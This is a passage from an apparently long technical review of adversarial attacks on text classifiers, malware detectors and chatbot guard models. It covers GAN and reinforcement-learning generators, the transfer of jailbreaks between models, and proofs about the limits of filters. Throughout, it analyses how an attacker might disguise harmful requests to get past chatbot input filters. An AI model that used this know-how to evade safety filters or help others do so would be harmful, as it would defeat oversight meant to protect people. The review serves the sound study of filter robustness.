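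Participants also recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-written. That would matter for spam or fake news, which has to convince a person, but it matters much less to someone trying to get past a chatbot's filter, because usually no person sees the message before it reaches the filter. The language model then has to interpret the message, and it may correctly process a sentence that a person finds odd, or miss a detail that a person would fill in. Human ratings are therefore only a rough guide to whether a disguised request would still work.

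### Blending words

One way round the gradient problem is to let the generator output a blend of words during training. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, give the standard recipe. For each candidate word i with probability π_i, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and compute

g_i = −log(−log u_i)

Picking the word with the largest value of log π_i + g_i is exactly the same as drawing a word at random with the given probabilities. Gumbel-Softmax replaces that pick with a set of shares that add up to 1:

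y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) ÷ sum over all words j of exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

τ, called the temperature, sets how evenly the shares are spread. The table shows the calculation of one draw for the three words above, with made-up random numbers.

| | good | fine | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Random number u | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| g | −0.19 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| log π + g | −0.88 | −0.17 | −1.24 |
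| Share if τ = 5 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Share if τ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Share if τ = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

"Fine" is drawn here by chance, although "good" was more probable. The classifier then receives a mixture of the three word vectors in these proportions. If each vector were a single number, say 2 for "good", 1 for "fine" and −3 for "bad", the mixture would be about 0.5 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be almost exactly 1, the value for "fine". The shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can now pass from the classifier back to the generator.

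At high temperatures, however, the generator trains on mixtures that no user could type. Low temperatures bring the mixtures close to real words but make the gradients erratic. When a word's log π rises slightly, its share y of the mixture rises by y(1 − y)/τ times as much, where τ is the temperature. For "good" in this draw, that multiplier is about 0.2 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.009 at 0.1. In another draw at 0.1, with "good" and "fine" almost tied, it would be about 2.5. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also describe a variant that passes the real word to the classifier and uses the mixture only to calculate the gradient.

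Gumbel-Softmax lets gradients pass through the generator's discrete sampling step. As in AdvGAN, the attacker still needs the gradients of the target, or of a local copy, during training.

### Rewarding finished texts

Reinforcement learning does without the target's gradients altogether. The generator writes a complete text, the target scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. Alsmadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, divides GANs that write ordinary text along much the same line, into those that use reinforcement learning and those that use substitutes such as Gumbel-Softmax. The usual rule, known as REINFORCE, is

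gradient of the average reward = average of (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log probability of the text

The baseline is typically a running average of earlier rewards. If the baseline is 0.4 and a text receives a reward of 0.7, training raises the probability of every word choice in that text, including those that didn't help. Training can separate the useful choices from the rest only over many repetitions. Jang and colleagues note that gradient estimates of this kind are right on average but vary so much that training is slow.

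Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, used this approach to rewrite spam. The target was a Naive Bayes filter, an old and simple design that adds up evidence from individual words and ignores their order. Wong trained it on emails from the energy company Enron, and it classified 96.0% of a separate set correctly. The generator's reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability that the rewritten message was not spam and the message's similarity to the original. A separate network, which Wong calls an impartial judge, measured that similarity. The filter took the place of a GAN's discriminator, so nothing in the system checked whether the output looked like real email.

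Most of the rewritten messages that Wong prints raised the filter's probability of "not spam" but left it far below the threshold. For a life insurance advertisement, the probability rose from 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, a thirteenfold increase of no practical use. One example crossed the threshold, going from 0.008 to 0.984. The original was a familiar type of scam, a letter from the son of a late president, and the rewrite was incoherent text that repeated the word "president".

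Later in training, the generator began to get high rewards by stringing together Enron's business jargon. Its output kept nothing of the original message, but the reward for passing the filter outweighed the penalty for dissimilarity. Every run then collapsed into repetitive output within four passes through the data, and Wong could not calculate an overall success rate. The size of the search space helps explain this. A vocabulary of 4,628 words allows about 10¹¹⁰ different 30-word messages, and hardly any of them are both readable and able to pass the filter.

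Reinforcement learning worked much better when the generator could already paraphrase. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) first trained a generator on five million pairs of paraphrases, with some misspellings mixed in. They then rewarded it for fooling the target, preserving the meaning and making few changes, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The generator lowered the accuracy of an IMDB review classifier from 89.95% to 18.5%. With the paraphrase training alone, it lowered accuracy to about 56%, so each stage contributed roughly half of the drop.

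Three human workers also labelled the sentiment of each of 100 successful examples, and 94.6% of their labels matched the sentiment of the original review. That is much better than most of the attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, though the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. But when the same workers rated how similar the original and rewritten reviews were, from 0 to 3, the average was only 1.9, so the rewritten reviews seem to have lost some content other than the sentiment.

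### A text counterpart to AdvGAN

Ren and colleagues' attack is the closest equivalent of AdvGAN for text in this literature, because it combines a generator, discriminators and a fixed target. The target was TextCNN, a small neural network then common in industry, and the attack had white-box access to it during training. The generator is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a review into a short list of numbers, and its decoder writes a review from that list and a requested sentiment. Training keeps the lists close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so the decoder can also write new reviews from random numbers.

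The objective has the same outline as AdvGAN's:

L = L_VAE + φL_adv + L_disc

L_VAE rewards the generator for reproducing the original review, so it serves roughly the same purpose as AdvGAN's limit on perturbation size. L_adv is the negative log of the probability that the target assigns to the wrong sentiment, and φ sets its weight. L_disc comes from two discriminators, one for each sentiment, which compare generated reviews with real reviews of the same sentiment. Gumbel-Softmax lets gradients from the target and the discriminators reach the generator.

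The table shows how often each attack fooled the target when altering an existing review. Ren and colleagues adapted DeepFool, another image attack, by substituting the nearest real words. TextBugger misspells important words or swaps them for synonyms.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.3% | not given |
| FGSM | 25.7% | 36.2% | 0.7 s |
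| DeepFool | 28.5% | 23.9% | not given |
| TextBugger | 85.1% | 90.5% | 0.05 s |
| Trained generator | 87.1% | 92.8% | 0.014 s |

The generator beat TextBugger by about two percentage points, a small gain for a much more complicated system. It also saves 0.036 seconds per text, but training took about one hour for Rotten Tomatoes and three for IMDB. An attacker would need to generate about 100,000 texts to make up for one hour of training. Adversarial training, which Ren and colleagues also tried, can use that many texts.

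The paper reports no human check of these altered reviews, so the 87.1% and 92.8% may include texts whose meaning had changed. In one printed example, the original review complains that a film spoiled a favourite novel. In the altered version, the reviewer seems to have "read" the film, and it is hard to tell what went wrong with the plot. The review still ends with "i think it sucks", yet the target classifier gave it a 94% probability of being positive. A person would still recognise the review as negative but would miss much of the complaint.

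The generator can also write reviews from scratch, which is closer to the position of an attacker facing a chatbot. Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 reviews for each of several values of φ. With no adversarial term, the target mislabelled 10.3% of them on one dataset and 20.1% on the other, because the generator's output was imperfect or the target made ordinary mistakes. Both the error rate and a measure of how unnatural the text was rose as φ increased. On average, fewer than 18% of the reviews' four-word sequences occurred in the training data, so the reviews were not copies.

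### What the discriminators contributed

Ren and colleagues then retrained the generator without the discriminators. In the table, "valid" means that a person reading the text would assign it the requested sentiment.

| Dataset | Discriminators | Fooled the target | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
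| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the attack looks slightly more successful but is nearly worthless. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get a "positive" review classified as negative is to insert a word like "bad". A person would then read the review as negative too, so the target's classification is correct. Tsai's digits had the same problem when 1s and 7s began to turn into real 2s.

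Together, the two columns limit how many texts could have been both valid and able to fool the target, as an attacker would want. On Rotten Tomatoes with discriminators, the share is between 65% and 75%, because rates of 90.2% and 75% must overlap by at least 65%. Without discriminators, it is between 9% and 15%, so a reported success rate of 94% could mean that fewer than one text in ten was useful to an attacker.

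When testing different φ values, Ren and colleagues judged the validity of 100 texts per setting by hand. If they did the same here, chance could shift each figure by up to about nine points either way, which cannot explain a gap of 60 points. The exact levels are less certain, because the paper does not mention outside judges or specify whether the judges knew which version they were reading.

AdvGAN depended less on its discriminator because the limit on pixel changes helped keep the digits recognisable without it. The text generator has no such limit when it writes from scratch, so it relies mainly on the discriminators to preserve the sentiment.

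They preserve it only in a general sense, though. A discriminator trained on real negative reviews can push the generator towards text that resembles negative reviews, but it doesn't compare the output with any particular opinion. An attacker who built the same system for a chatbot filter would train the discriminator on real harmful requests. The discriminator would then reward messages for looking like harmful requests, while the adversarial term rewarded them for looking safe. The review experiment had the same conflict, and the generator found texts that satisfied both objectives because TextCNN and the discriminators had learned different things. Such texts may be much harder to find against a more accurate guard model.

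### Malware detectors and yes-or-no features

The most complete success of a GAN on discrete inputs was against classifiers that detect malicious programs, a real kind of security filter. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) attacked classifiers that represent a program as a list of 160 ones and zeros. Each digit records whether the program calls a particular system function, such as the one that writes a file. The attacker knows which functions are on the list but not what type of classifier is in use.

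MalGAN takes a list of the functions a malicious program calls, along with some random numbers, and produces a value between 0 and 1 for every function. Values above 0.5 are rounded to one. MalGAN can only change zeros to ones, because removing a function could stop the program from working, while an extra call should do no harm. During training, it passes the unrounded values to a local copy of the detector so that gradients can flow. Gumbel-Softmax serves the same purpose for words, but MalGAN's method is simpler because each feature has only two possible values.

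Hu and Tan trained the copy on the real detector's classifications and continually updated it using the generator's latest output, much as AdvGAN's dynamic distillation does. The table shows the share of malware detected in a test set when the attacker's models and the detector were trained on different programs.

| Type of detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.95% | 0.80% |
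| Logistic regression | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 94.45% | 0.00% |

Combining five detectors by vote did not help because the generator already evaded most of them. An older method, which changes one feature at a time using the gradients of a copy of the detector, was much less effective. The random forest still caught 90.96% of the test examples it produced. Retraining the copy on the altered examples lowered detection to 46.18% on the programs used for training, but detection stayed at 90.12% on new ones.

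These figures describe altered lists of ones and zeros. Hu and Tan do not report rebuilding any program with the extra calls and running it, so the claim that the malware would still work rests on the argument that adding calls is harmless. They also trained all the detectors themselves and did not test a commercial antivirus product. The results are strong evidence that a generator can defeat a classifier that relies on a short list of yes-or-no features, even after a round of retraining, but they are weaker evidence about malware in circulation.

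This attack does not break the program because adding a function call leaves the existing calls unchanged. Text has no similar rule, since an added word can change what all the others mean.

During training, the detector only reported whether a program was malicious, without giving a score. An attacker can learn just as much from each response of a chatbot that only blocks a message or lets it through, so hiding the score is not a complete protection. MalGAN did need many verdicts, however. Against the random forest, the detection rate fell to almost zero after about 40 passes through the training data, which contained roughly 32,000 malicious programs. If MalGAN requested a new verdict for every altered program in every pass, it made about 1.3 million queries.

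### How far the results extend to chatbot filters

As with AdvGAN, nobody seems to have published a test of Ren and colleagues' generator on a chatbot's input filter. The closest work by name, *CAVGAN* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), trains a GAN on the internal representations of open language models, both to weaken the models' refusals and to recognise harmful requests. Chatbot users can send text but cannot change these representations directly, so *CAVGAN* does not test how a filter would handle a typed message.

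The targets in the text experiments were also far simpler than current guard models. Naive Bayes ignores word order, and TextCNN looks at short runs of words, so a few misleading terms can outweigh the rest of a message. Stray words are probably less effective against a guard like Llama Guard, which is itself a language model, but such classifiers can still be fooled. Morris and colleagues report an example, from the strict version of their attack, in which changing "film" to "films" in a negative review made BERT, an earlier pretrained language model, classify it as positive.

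A more practical difference is how much access the attacker has to the target. Ren and colleagues needed the target's gradients, which anyone can compute for a guard model with published weights. Wong needed its probabilities, as did Vijayaraghavan and Roy. A private chatbot service usually provides neither, and its refusals are less informative than a malware detector's verdicts because they may come from either the filter or the language model behind it. An attacker who trained a generator on these responses would partly be learning the language model's behavior instead of the filter's, and would have to send a very large number of suspicious messages from accounts that the operator can close.

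The experiments also required altered text to preserve less of its meaning than a chatbot attack would. An altered negative film review counts as valid if it is still negative overall. The altered complaint about the novel met that standard even though it had lost its details. A request for instructions consists mostly of details, so similar changes in wording could leave the language model answering a different question.

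None of these studies included a second system that had to understand the altered text, so their success rates measure only how often the text fooled a classifier. To get a request past a chatbot's input filter, an attacker also needs the chatbot to understand the altered text. The small generators of 2017 to 2020 would probably be a poor choice for testing both steps together, since modern language models can paraphrase far better, and researchers who have trained attackers against guard models have used language models instead.

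## Why an attack on one classifier can work on another

An attacker who can't inspect a chatbot's private filter can develop an attack on another classifier, such as a guard model with published weights, and hope the same inputs fool the private filter. Classifiers trained separately for the same task often make the same mistakes. This is well established for images, but results for language models are mixed, and how far they apply to filters depends on what the filters have in common.

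### Three things called transfer

Transfer usually means that an adversarial example made to fool one model, the source, also fools another, the target. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Szegedy and colleagues noticed this in the same work that showed adversarial examples exist in neural networks, and Papernot and colleagues later found it between different types of model.

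Imitation, in which an attacker trains a local copy on the target's answers to queries, is separate from transfer. AdvGAN's black-box attack involves both, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as independent of transfer. Updating the copy during the attack makes its mistakes more likely to carry over to the target, as AdvGAN's CIFAR-10 results showed. MalGAN also updated its copy, and it evaded even detectors trained on different programs from the ones it was trained on. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that if a copy is close enough to the target, an attacker can use it to exploit any weakness that a white-box attack would find.

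People also say that a method transfers from images to text. An example is the film-review generator by Ren and colleagues, which has an objective much like AdvGAN's. This kind of transfer doesn't mean that any single message will fool two filters.

Researchers calculate transfer rates in different ways, so the figures need careful interpretation. Tramèr and colleagues count only cases where both models classified the original correctly and the altered version fooled the model used to create it. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 messages that both a local copy and the real filter had classified correctly. If 500 fool the local copy, and 300 of those but none of the others fool the real filter, the transfer rate is 60%, although only 30% of the attacker's messages got through.

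### Two filters with straight boundaries

The simplest filter is linear. It represents a message as a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. The weights form an arrow that points in the direction that raises the score fastest. For two filters, the cosine of the angle between their arrows measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

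Suppose that both filters score a message 0.5 above their thresholds, so both block it. An attacker who can see only filter A changes the message by a step of length 1 directly against A's arrow. A's score falls by 1, to 0.5 below its threshold, and A lets the message through. For filter B,

new score relative to the threshold = 0.5 − cosine

| Cosine | B's score after the step | B's verdict | Step length at which B's score reaches the threshold |
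|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | passes | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | passes | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | blocked | 1 |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | blocked | 1.67 |
| 0 | +0.5 | blocked | no length is enough |

Filters therefore share this mistake when their arrows are 37 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.8) but not when they are 73 degrees apart (0.3). The attacker can make up for poor agreement with a longer step, but this changes the message more. B's operator can also lower B's threshold. If the message started 0.9 above the threshold instead of 0.5, the original step would leave it blocked even at a cosine of 0.8, but B would also block more harmless messages.

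### Gradients and model complexity

Real classifiers have curved boundaries, but for a small change the gradient does the job of the weight arrow. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a general version of the rule:

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × size of the target's gradient × cosine

Here ε is the length of the step, and the cosine is of the angle between the gradients of the source and the target. When the cosine is 1, the attack does as much damage as a white-box attack on the target would.

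In the example, the target's gradient had length 1, but its length matters as much as the angle. If filter B's gradient had length 2 and the message still scored 0.5 above the threshold, a step with a cosine of only 0.3 would lower B's score by 0.6, and the message would pass. A target whose score changes too sharply in response to small changes in the input is therefore vulnerable even to a poorly aligned attack.

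Demontis and colleagues tested whether attacks built on one classifier (the source) work on another (the target), using classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s and detectors of malicious Android apps. They trained sources and targets on separate data and never queried the targets. For the digit classifiers, the more similar the source's and target's gradients were, the closer the transferred attack came to matching a white-box attack, which is built with full access to the target. Sources trained on a fifth as much data worked about as well, so an attacker may need only a modest sample of data like the target's.

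Attacks built on simpler models transferred better to other models. A complex model can fit its training data so closely that it picks up quirks of particular examples, and an attack built on it may exploit a quirk that other models don't have. Among target models of the same type, the more complex ones tended to have larger gradients and were easier to fool.

Whether an attack works on another classifier also depends on the kind of change the attacker can make. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool on the digit images. One tree checked whether a pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack changed the outcome of that check by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. The digit attack altered almost every pixel a little, so it was likely to change the outcome of some check in every tree. The malware attack could add at most 30 features out of 5,000, and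 it worked much less well against random forests. Changing a few words in a message is more like the malware attack.

The gradient rule explains transfer better than it predicts it. An attacker can't measure the angle to a private filter's gradient, and replacing a word is rarely a small enough step for the approximation to be reliable.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

An attack can usually succeed in more than one direction. Tramèr and colleagues calculate the maximum number of these directions that can be at right angles to one another. If a step works whenever its cosine with the gradient is at least α, the maximum is 1/α², rounded down, provided the input has at least that many features. A minimum cosine of 0.5 allows four such directions, and 0.1 allows 100. The more directions work against each of two models, the more likely it is that some work against both.

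Tramèr and colleagues tested this by searching for such directions in pairs of MNIST digit classifiers. The table gives averages per image. "Random mixtures" are perturbations drawn at random from the space the directions span.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fooled the source | Of these, also fooled the target | Random mixtures that fooled the source | Random mixtures that fooled the target |
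|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The figure of about 25 dimensions in the paper's abstract comes from the fully connected pair. The convolutional networks, which are closer to the image classifiers people use, shared only about two directions. Even so, most of the random mixtures transferred, so an attack can transfer between two models that share few weaknesses.

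Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the points where a model switches from one class to another. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 away from it. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target had been adversarially trained. The perturbations had length 5, enough to cross both boundaries easily. But that is a large change, equivalent to shifting each of the 784 pixels by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

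An attack transfers more easily if it goes well past the decision boundary of the classifier it was made against. AdvGAN's loss stops rewarding the generator as soon as the copy of the target classifier makes the desired mistake, so the images may cross the copy's boundary only narrowly. That could be part of the reason so few images made against a static copy fooled the CIFAR-10 targets.

Some attacks transfer without any source model. To attack classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted every image towards the other class by a fixed amount. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. A similar shift worked on malware detectors and changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average. The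 models shared these weaknesses because they had learned the same difference between the classes.

Two classifiers can both be accurate and easy to fool without falling for the same adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset, made by adding a marker to images of 3s and 7s. The marker was two central pixels that had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this marker, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the pixels together, and it relied on the marker. Before the marker was added, over 60% of attacks on one model also worked on the other. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. An attacker could still fool both models by combining the changes that fooled each one.

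### Patterns in the data that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image data contains many patterns that predict the right class, though people can't see them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training reinforces any pattern that helps, so separately trained models learn many of the same fragile patterns and share the same weaknesses.

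In the main experiment, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to another class, then changed its label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifiers trained with randomly chosen wrong labels got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from anything visible in the pictures would lead to wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the stricter version. To reach these accuracies, the classifiers must have learned real information about the classes from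 the perturbations.

Goh objects that traces of the visible features could account for some of the accuracy with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this but describe the effect as small. The effect can't explain the result of the stricter version, where the visible features would have lowered the score.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images that they had altered and relabelled using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are not many, but another experiment supports the link. Nakkiran built perturbations that do not transfer, and found that a classifier could not learn anything useful from them. His result also means that adversarial examples can have other causes.

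*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later argued that the fragile patterns depend on the same underlying patterns as the robust features. If so, a developer may find it hard to remove the fragile patterns without losing something useful.

Text has comparable patterns, though people can often see them. Wong's spam generator learned to produce company jargon, which was good evidence of genuine email in the Enron archive. Another filter trained on the same archive would probably have made the same mistake, but one trained on a hospital's email might not have.

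### What happens with text

Attacks on text classifiers have transferred fairly well. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) tested triggers, short phrases that cause errors when added to many different texts. Triggers made against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, also worked on a BERT classifier of film reviews. BERT classified about 92% of the reviews correctly without the triggers, which reduced its accuracy by 14% to 51%. They also reduced the accuracy of another LSTM, trained on a different set of reviews, by 18% to 34%.

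The source and target classifiers here shared either training data or design. An earlier paper on the same kind of attack, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), also notes that its models were all trained on the same dataset. Two filters from unrelated companies might not share training data or design.

A successful attack on a chatbot has to make it answer a harmful request, not just mislabel a text. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that nonsense strings developed on small open models could do this to several commercial chatbots, and many people concluded that such strings work on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested that conclusion on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024).

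Meade and colleagues measured how much a string increased the share of harmful requests that a model answered. For three of the models, strings developed on the combinations of models that Zou and colleagues had used produced no average increase. Strings made for the 7-billion-parameter version of the Llama 2 chatbot didn't work on the 13-billion version, or the other way round. They reproduced the earlier result for GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

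The resistant models had all undergone preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people (or a model standing in for them) rate more highly. Other models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. They looked safe in ordinary tests but were much easier to attack, and some were imitations of larger, safer models. A copy can therefore reproduce a target's refusals without its resistance to attack, so a weakness found in the copy may not exist in the target.

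Part of this failure came from strings that had little effect even on the model they were made for. Strings made for the larger Llama 2 model increased its harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer. Meade and colleagues also tested only one method of finding strings, and they say that strings able to transfer to the resistant models may exist.

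Attacking chatbots with images is no more reliable. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models that accept both pictures and text. Images that made one model answer harmful requests rarely did the same to others. Some transferred partially between models that started from the same weights but received different amounts of training, though even this failed if one model was trained in one stage and the other in two. The paper suggests that an image may give the attacker so much freedom that the search can settle on a solution specific to one model.

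### Similarity between language models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a pattern in these mixed results. They gave 20 open chatbots 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. A prompt's strength against a model is the average score of its ten answers, and its success is the highest score.

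Angell and colleagues compared two models by their representations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar representations in each model. The similarity of the two models is the number of prompts that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the lists share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts in total, and the similarity is one third.

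"Transfer" here means how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts whether it succeeds on another. Pairs of very similar models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Transfer can be strong even if few prompts succeed on the target model, so it doesn't measure the share of attacks that carry over.

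Similar models often come from the same developer and were trained on much of the same text, so the correlation alone does not show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made some pairs of models from different families more similar by training one on the other's answers. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared prompts out of 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, strong attacks on the retrained model then worked better on the model it had learned from. This is good evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, but three pairs are too few to establish how large the effect is in general.

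These results are more consistent with those of Meade and colleagues than they first appear. Similarity between models can help a strong attack transfer, but it can't help much if the attack hardly works on the source model, as with the larger Llama 2 model.

Angell and colleagues took only answers to harmless questions from the imitated model. They also trained on harmful requests, but paired these with the retrained model's own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing. An attacker could therefore imitate a chatbot this way without sending it a stream of suspicious requests. Imitating a filter is harder. A chatbot's answer to a harmless question contains hundreds of words to learn from, but a filter lets nearly every harmless message through, so the attacker learns almost nothing about which messages it would block.

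### What guard models share

Two guard models may have much more in common than two arbitrary classifiers. Meta built Llama Guard from Llama 2, and other developers can start from the same public language model or train on the same public examples of harmful requests. Guards built on the same model usually keep its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A different tokeniser may split an unusual string into a different sequence of tokens, and the string can then lose its effect. Each thing that two guards share probably makes their gradients more alike, which corresponds to a higher cosine in the linear example.

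Direct evidence about filters is limited. Hackett and colleagues (2025) reported that information from an open model can make attacks on closed filters more successful. The larger studies of language models, by Meade and colleagues and Angell and colleagues, tested whether chatbots would answer harmful requests, not whether a guard would flag those requests. Later training can also make two guards disagree even if they started from the same model, as happened with some models that accept images.

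Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers around a chatbot because a developer can check and update them independently. Their results suggest that this independence is limited. If a guard classifier and a chatbot come from the same base model, they may represent a disguised request similarly, and a disguise that weakens the chatbot's refusals might also lower the guard's score. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Training the guard for its different job may correct some of the weaknesses it got from the base model.

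### When the chatbot has to understand the message too

An attacker can make up for poor agreement between filters with a longer step, but only while the chatbot can still understand the message. In the linear example, suppose the chatbot can work out the request after a change of length 1 but not after one of length 1.5. At a cosine of 0.8, a change only slightly longer than 0.625 gets past filter B, and the chatbot can still understand the request. At a cosine of 0.3, the change has to be longer than 1.67, so the attacker could fool filter B but would get nothing useful because the chatbot couldn't follow the message.

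A transfer rate alone doesn't show how often an attack succeeds, because the chatbot also has to understand the altered message. If 60% of the messages that fool a local copy of the filter also fool the real one, and the chatbot understands 50% of that same starting group, the share that meets both conditions could be as low as 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 30%, which is probably too high because the messages with the largest changes are the most likely to fool a second filter and the least likely to make sense.

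Careless scoring can hide this problem. Angell and colleagues found that weaker automatic judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak just because the model did not refuse, even if the answer contained nothing harmful. Such a judge would count a vague reply to a garbled request as a success, making the attack seem to transfer much better than it does.

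## What has been proved about the limits of filtering

Researchers have proved that, for some chatbots, any filter that runs much faster than the chatbot will either let harmful requests through or block innocent ones. Other proofs concern how hard it is to detect an altered input or to judge what a text means. All of these proofs rely on assumptions that real services only partly meet.

### Filters that run much faster than the model

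*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves the result that bears most directly on input filters. For some language models and harmful prompts, no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers devised in the 1990s to keep messages unreadable until a later time. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of steps that must happen one after another, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. If the model has time for those steps and the filter doesn't, an attacker can make the harmful part of a prompt depend on solving the puzzle. Nobody has proved that any puzzle has this property, though decades of experience in cryptography support the leading candidate.

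More exactly, take any model M that spends about t steps on each token, and any sufficiently varied source G of innocent prompts. Then there is a modified, somewhat slower model M′ and a source G′ of disguised harmful prompts such that:

1. M′ responds to a disguised prompt almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful request inside it.
2. M′ responds to nearly all prompts from G exactly as M does.
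3. For some fixed ε between 0 and 1, every filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps blocks prompts from G′ at almost the same rate as prompts from G.

Because of the third condition, the filter can block more disguised prompts only by also blocking more innocent ones. For example, if the percentages of disguised and innocent prompts it blocks differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, a filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts blocks at most 1.1% of disguised ones.

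The theorem doesn't specify ε, which makes it hard to apply to a real guard model. Suppose the chatbot spends 10¹² steps. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 10⁶ steps, a millionth of the chatbot's work. If ε is 0.9, it is about 6 × 10¹⁰, or 6%. A guard that does a hundredth of the chatbot's work is far above the first limit but below the second. Ball and colleagues point out that guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect, but this alone doesn't show that the theorem covers them.

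### A model made for the proof

M′ contains a special routine for recovering and following disguised requests, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behavior is contrived. But they argue that an outside filter, with no access to a model's weights, has to work for every model, including one like this. They also note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

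The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who guarantees that a low-compute filter will work in front of any model. It is much weaker evidence of how often a given filter fails in front of an ordinary chatbot, because it describes the worst case for the choice of model as well as for the prompt. For a model like M′, though, the filter adds almost no work for the attacker, because G′ runs about as fast as G.

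The main theorem leaves open whether a filter as capable as the model would do better. Ball and colleagues prove two variants that cover such filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public key and keeping the matching private one. They also prove a result about filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It covers only edits that a hidden watermark could survive, so it might not apply to a filter that rephrases prompts more thoroughly.

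None of these proofs covers a filter that reads the model's internal state. The model has to decode the disguised request at some point, and its internal activations might then reveal what the request is. This is one reason for the interest in probes, which are small classifiers that read those activations.

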